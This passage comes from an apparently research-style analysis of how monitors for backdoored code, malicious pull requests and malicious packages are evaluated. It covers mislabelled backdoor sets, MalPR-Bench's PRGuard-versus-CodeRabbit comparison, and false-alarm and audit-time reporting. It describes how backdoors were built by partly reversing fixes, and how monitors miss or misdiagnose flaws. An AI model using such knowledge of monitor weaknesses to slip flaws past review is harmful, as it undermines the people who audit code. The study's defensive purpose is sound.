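Researchers in vulnerability detection ran into these problems earlier. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul because existing collections of vulnerable functions had many wrong labels and duplicates. Their models missed more vulnerable functions on PrimeVul than on an older collection, probably largely because the data is cleaner, though the functions may also be harder to detect.

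Collections of backdoored programs can have similar faults. Debsarkar and Nahata found that simple text features, which don't require running the code, outscored most of the monitors tested on a standard set of honest and backdoored programs. They also found that about one in seven of the set's labelled backdoors failed validity checks.

Mislabelled programs can make a worse monitor rank above a better one. Suppose one in seven of the programs labelled as backdoored does nothing harmful. A perfect monitor would not flag those programs, so its measured detection rate would be 86%. A worse monitor that recognised the writing style of whoever made the backdoors could flag the harmless programs too and score 95%. Lily's test avoids this problem because Lily triggered every backdoor at least once.

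Labels for real packages have a different weakness. Montaruli and colleagues took their labels from public databases of malicious packages and also examined the releases that their detectors flagged. A malicious release that nobody reported and no detector flagged was counted as honest. Such missed releases can only make the detection rate look too high. If there were 50 of them, the strict threshold would have caught 92 of 266 malicious releases (35%) instead of 92 of 216 (43%).

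### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

A monitor can flag a backdoored change because of something harmless elsewhere in it. Most tests count this as a detection, but MalPR-Bench gives full credit only if the reviewer blocks the change, names the actual flaw and points to the code that proves it.

The collection contains 89 malicious pull requests and 50 benign controls from 44 projects. Chen and colleagues drew the malicious ones from several sources:

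- 33 come from projects' histories, from the period after an incomplete security fix and before the patch that finished it. The researchers used 14 of these to develop PRGuard and kept the other 19 for testing.
- 44 come from public security advisories. The researchers took a real fix and left out or reversed part of the protection.
- 12 are previously unknown flaws that PRGuard itself found in five live projects. The researchers confirmed each with a working demonstration.

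Each control is the same change with the complete fix. The label "malicious" means that the reviewer should treat the author as malicious, even if no one is known to have intended harm. Most of the flaws began as ordinary mistakes or as the researchers' own edits, so they can reasonably stand in for deniable backdoors but not for a hidden password or a root shell.

For each pull request, Chen and colleagues wrote down in advance which flaw a reviewer had to find and what evidence would establish it. Two language models then graded the reviews without knowing which system had written them. Two people settled the models' disagreements and spot-checked the grades on which they agreed.

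One pull request let users resume an earlier task by supplying its identifier, but the program never checked that the task belonged to their project. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the user's browser displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would not have added the missing project check.

To avoid such mistakes, PRGuard collects related code from the rest of the project, identifies specific flaws the change might have, and then checks each one against the code in a separate step. It blocks a change only if the evidence supports a flaw. Chen and colleagues compared PRGuard, running on the language model DeepSeek v4-pro, with CodeRabbit on 31 pull requests.

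| Pull requests | CodeRabbit: blocked | CodeRabbit: full credit | PRGuard: blocked | PRGuard: full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 12 that PRGuard had found | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 19 |

CodeRabbit blocked more of the 31 flaws, but PRGuard got full credit for diagnosing more of them. PRGuard's lead in diagnosis comes entirely from the 12 flaws that it had originally found itself. On the other 19, CodeRabbit did better on both measures. PRGuard had found the 12 with a different model, GPT-5.5, but the same method, so including them still favours PRGuard. The comparison clearly shows that the reviewer that blocks more flaws can diagnose fewer, but it is poor evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer.

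The gap was largest where a necessary check was missing. Both systems blocked 9 of the 14 changes of this kind, but PRGuard named the flaw in nine and CodeRabbit in three. CodeRabbit also named none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the changed files, though it named 16 of the other 24. Giving a reviewer access to the whole project may not be enough. In a small trial on three such changes, OpenAI's Codex could search the whole project. It blocked the change in four of six attempts but never named the right flaw.

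A monitor can also name a flaw without blocking the code. On 63 test cases that exclude PRGuard's own discoveries, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 named the flaw in 54 but blocked only 43. With DeepSeek, it named the flaw in 52, blocked 49 and earned full credit for 44. These figures come from a single run. When Chen and colleagues repeated 44 of the cases, the decision to block changed in up to a quarter of them.

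A wrong diagnosis matters most if the auditor checks only the reported problem. In the earlier example, these shorter audits were not worthwhile if the explanation misled the auditor on more than about 38% of flagged backdoors. CodeRabbit's explanation was wrong for 8 of the 24 changes it blocked (33%), and for 6 of 10 among PRGuard's discoveries.

The 50 controls are too few to measure the low false-alarm rates that matter for a small audit budget. PRGuard blocked five of them with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek, which gives 95% confidence intervals for the false-alarm rate of about 3% to 22% and 2% to 19%. Even zero false alarms would show only that the rate was below about 6%. That could still mean 600 alerts per 10,000 changes, and the invented organisation can audit only 50. CodeRabbit raised no false alarms on six controls, which is compatible with any rate up to 39%.

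It isn't clear whether ordinary changes would raise more or fewer false alarms than these controls. A control contains the same sensitive code as its flawed version, which should make it harder to clear than a routine edit. But it also adds a visible protection, which may reassure the reviewer. In the FFmpeg and Linux tests, models distinguished vulnerable commits from security fixes more easily than from ordinary changes.

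### What a comparable report would state

Montaruli and colleagues' PyPI results come closest to what a reader needs to compare monitors. The table includes them as an example of a fuller report.

| What to state | Package classifier on PyPI |
|---|---|
| The unit | One release |
| Both sample sizes | 91,608 honest and 216 malicious releases |
| Detection at two or more low false-positive rates, with 95% intervals | 43% (36% to 49%) at 0.088%; 83% (78% to 88%) at 0.85% |
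| A baseline that does not analyse the code | Not reported |
| Audit minutes per alert | About one, taken from earlier interviews |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts as if every release were independent. Many releases are near-copies of one another, so the true uncertainty is larger, and a report should also give the number of distinct campaigns or backdoors.

A suitable baseline would use only facts such as package size, file count or the age of the author's account. If it scores nearly as well as the monitor on a specially built collection, the monitor may be relying on traces of how the researchers assembled it. On live PyPI uploads, a package's age is real evidence, so a monitor that reads the code has to outperform age alone to be worth running.

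Audit time is the hardest figure to find. Montaruli and colleagues assumed that checking an alert takes one minute, but they did not time anyone doing it. Lily's developers counted the lines in each report, and MalGuard's developers asked 24 volunteers to rate the tool's explanations, but neither line counts nor ratings can be converted into minutes. Developers could time the people who already check their alerts and report the times for honest and malicious items separately. The time for honest items matters most for the budget, because these items take up nearly all of an auditor's week.
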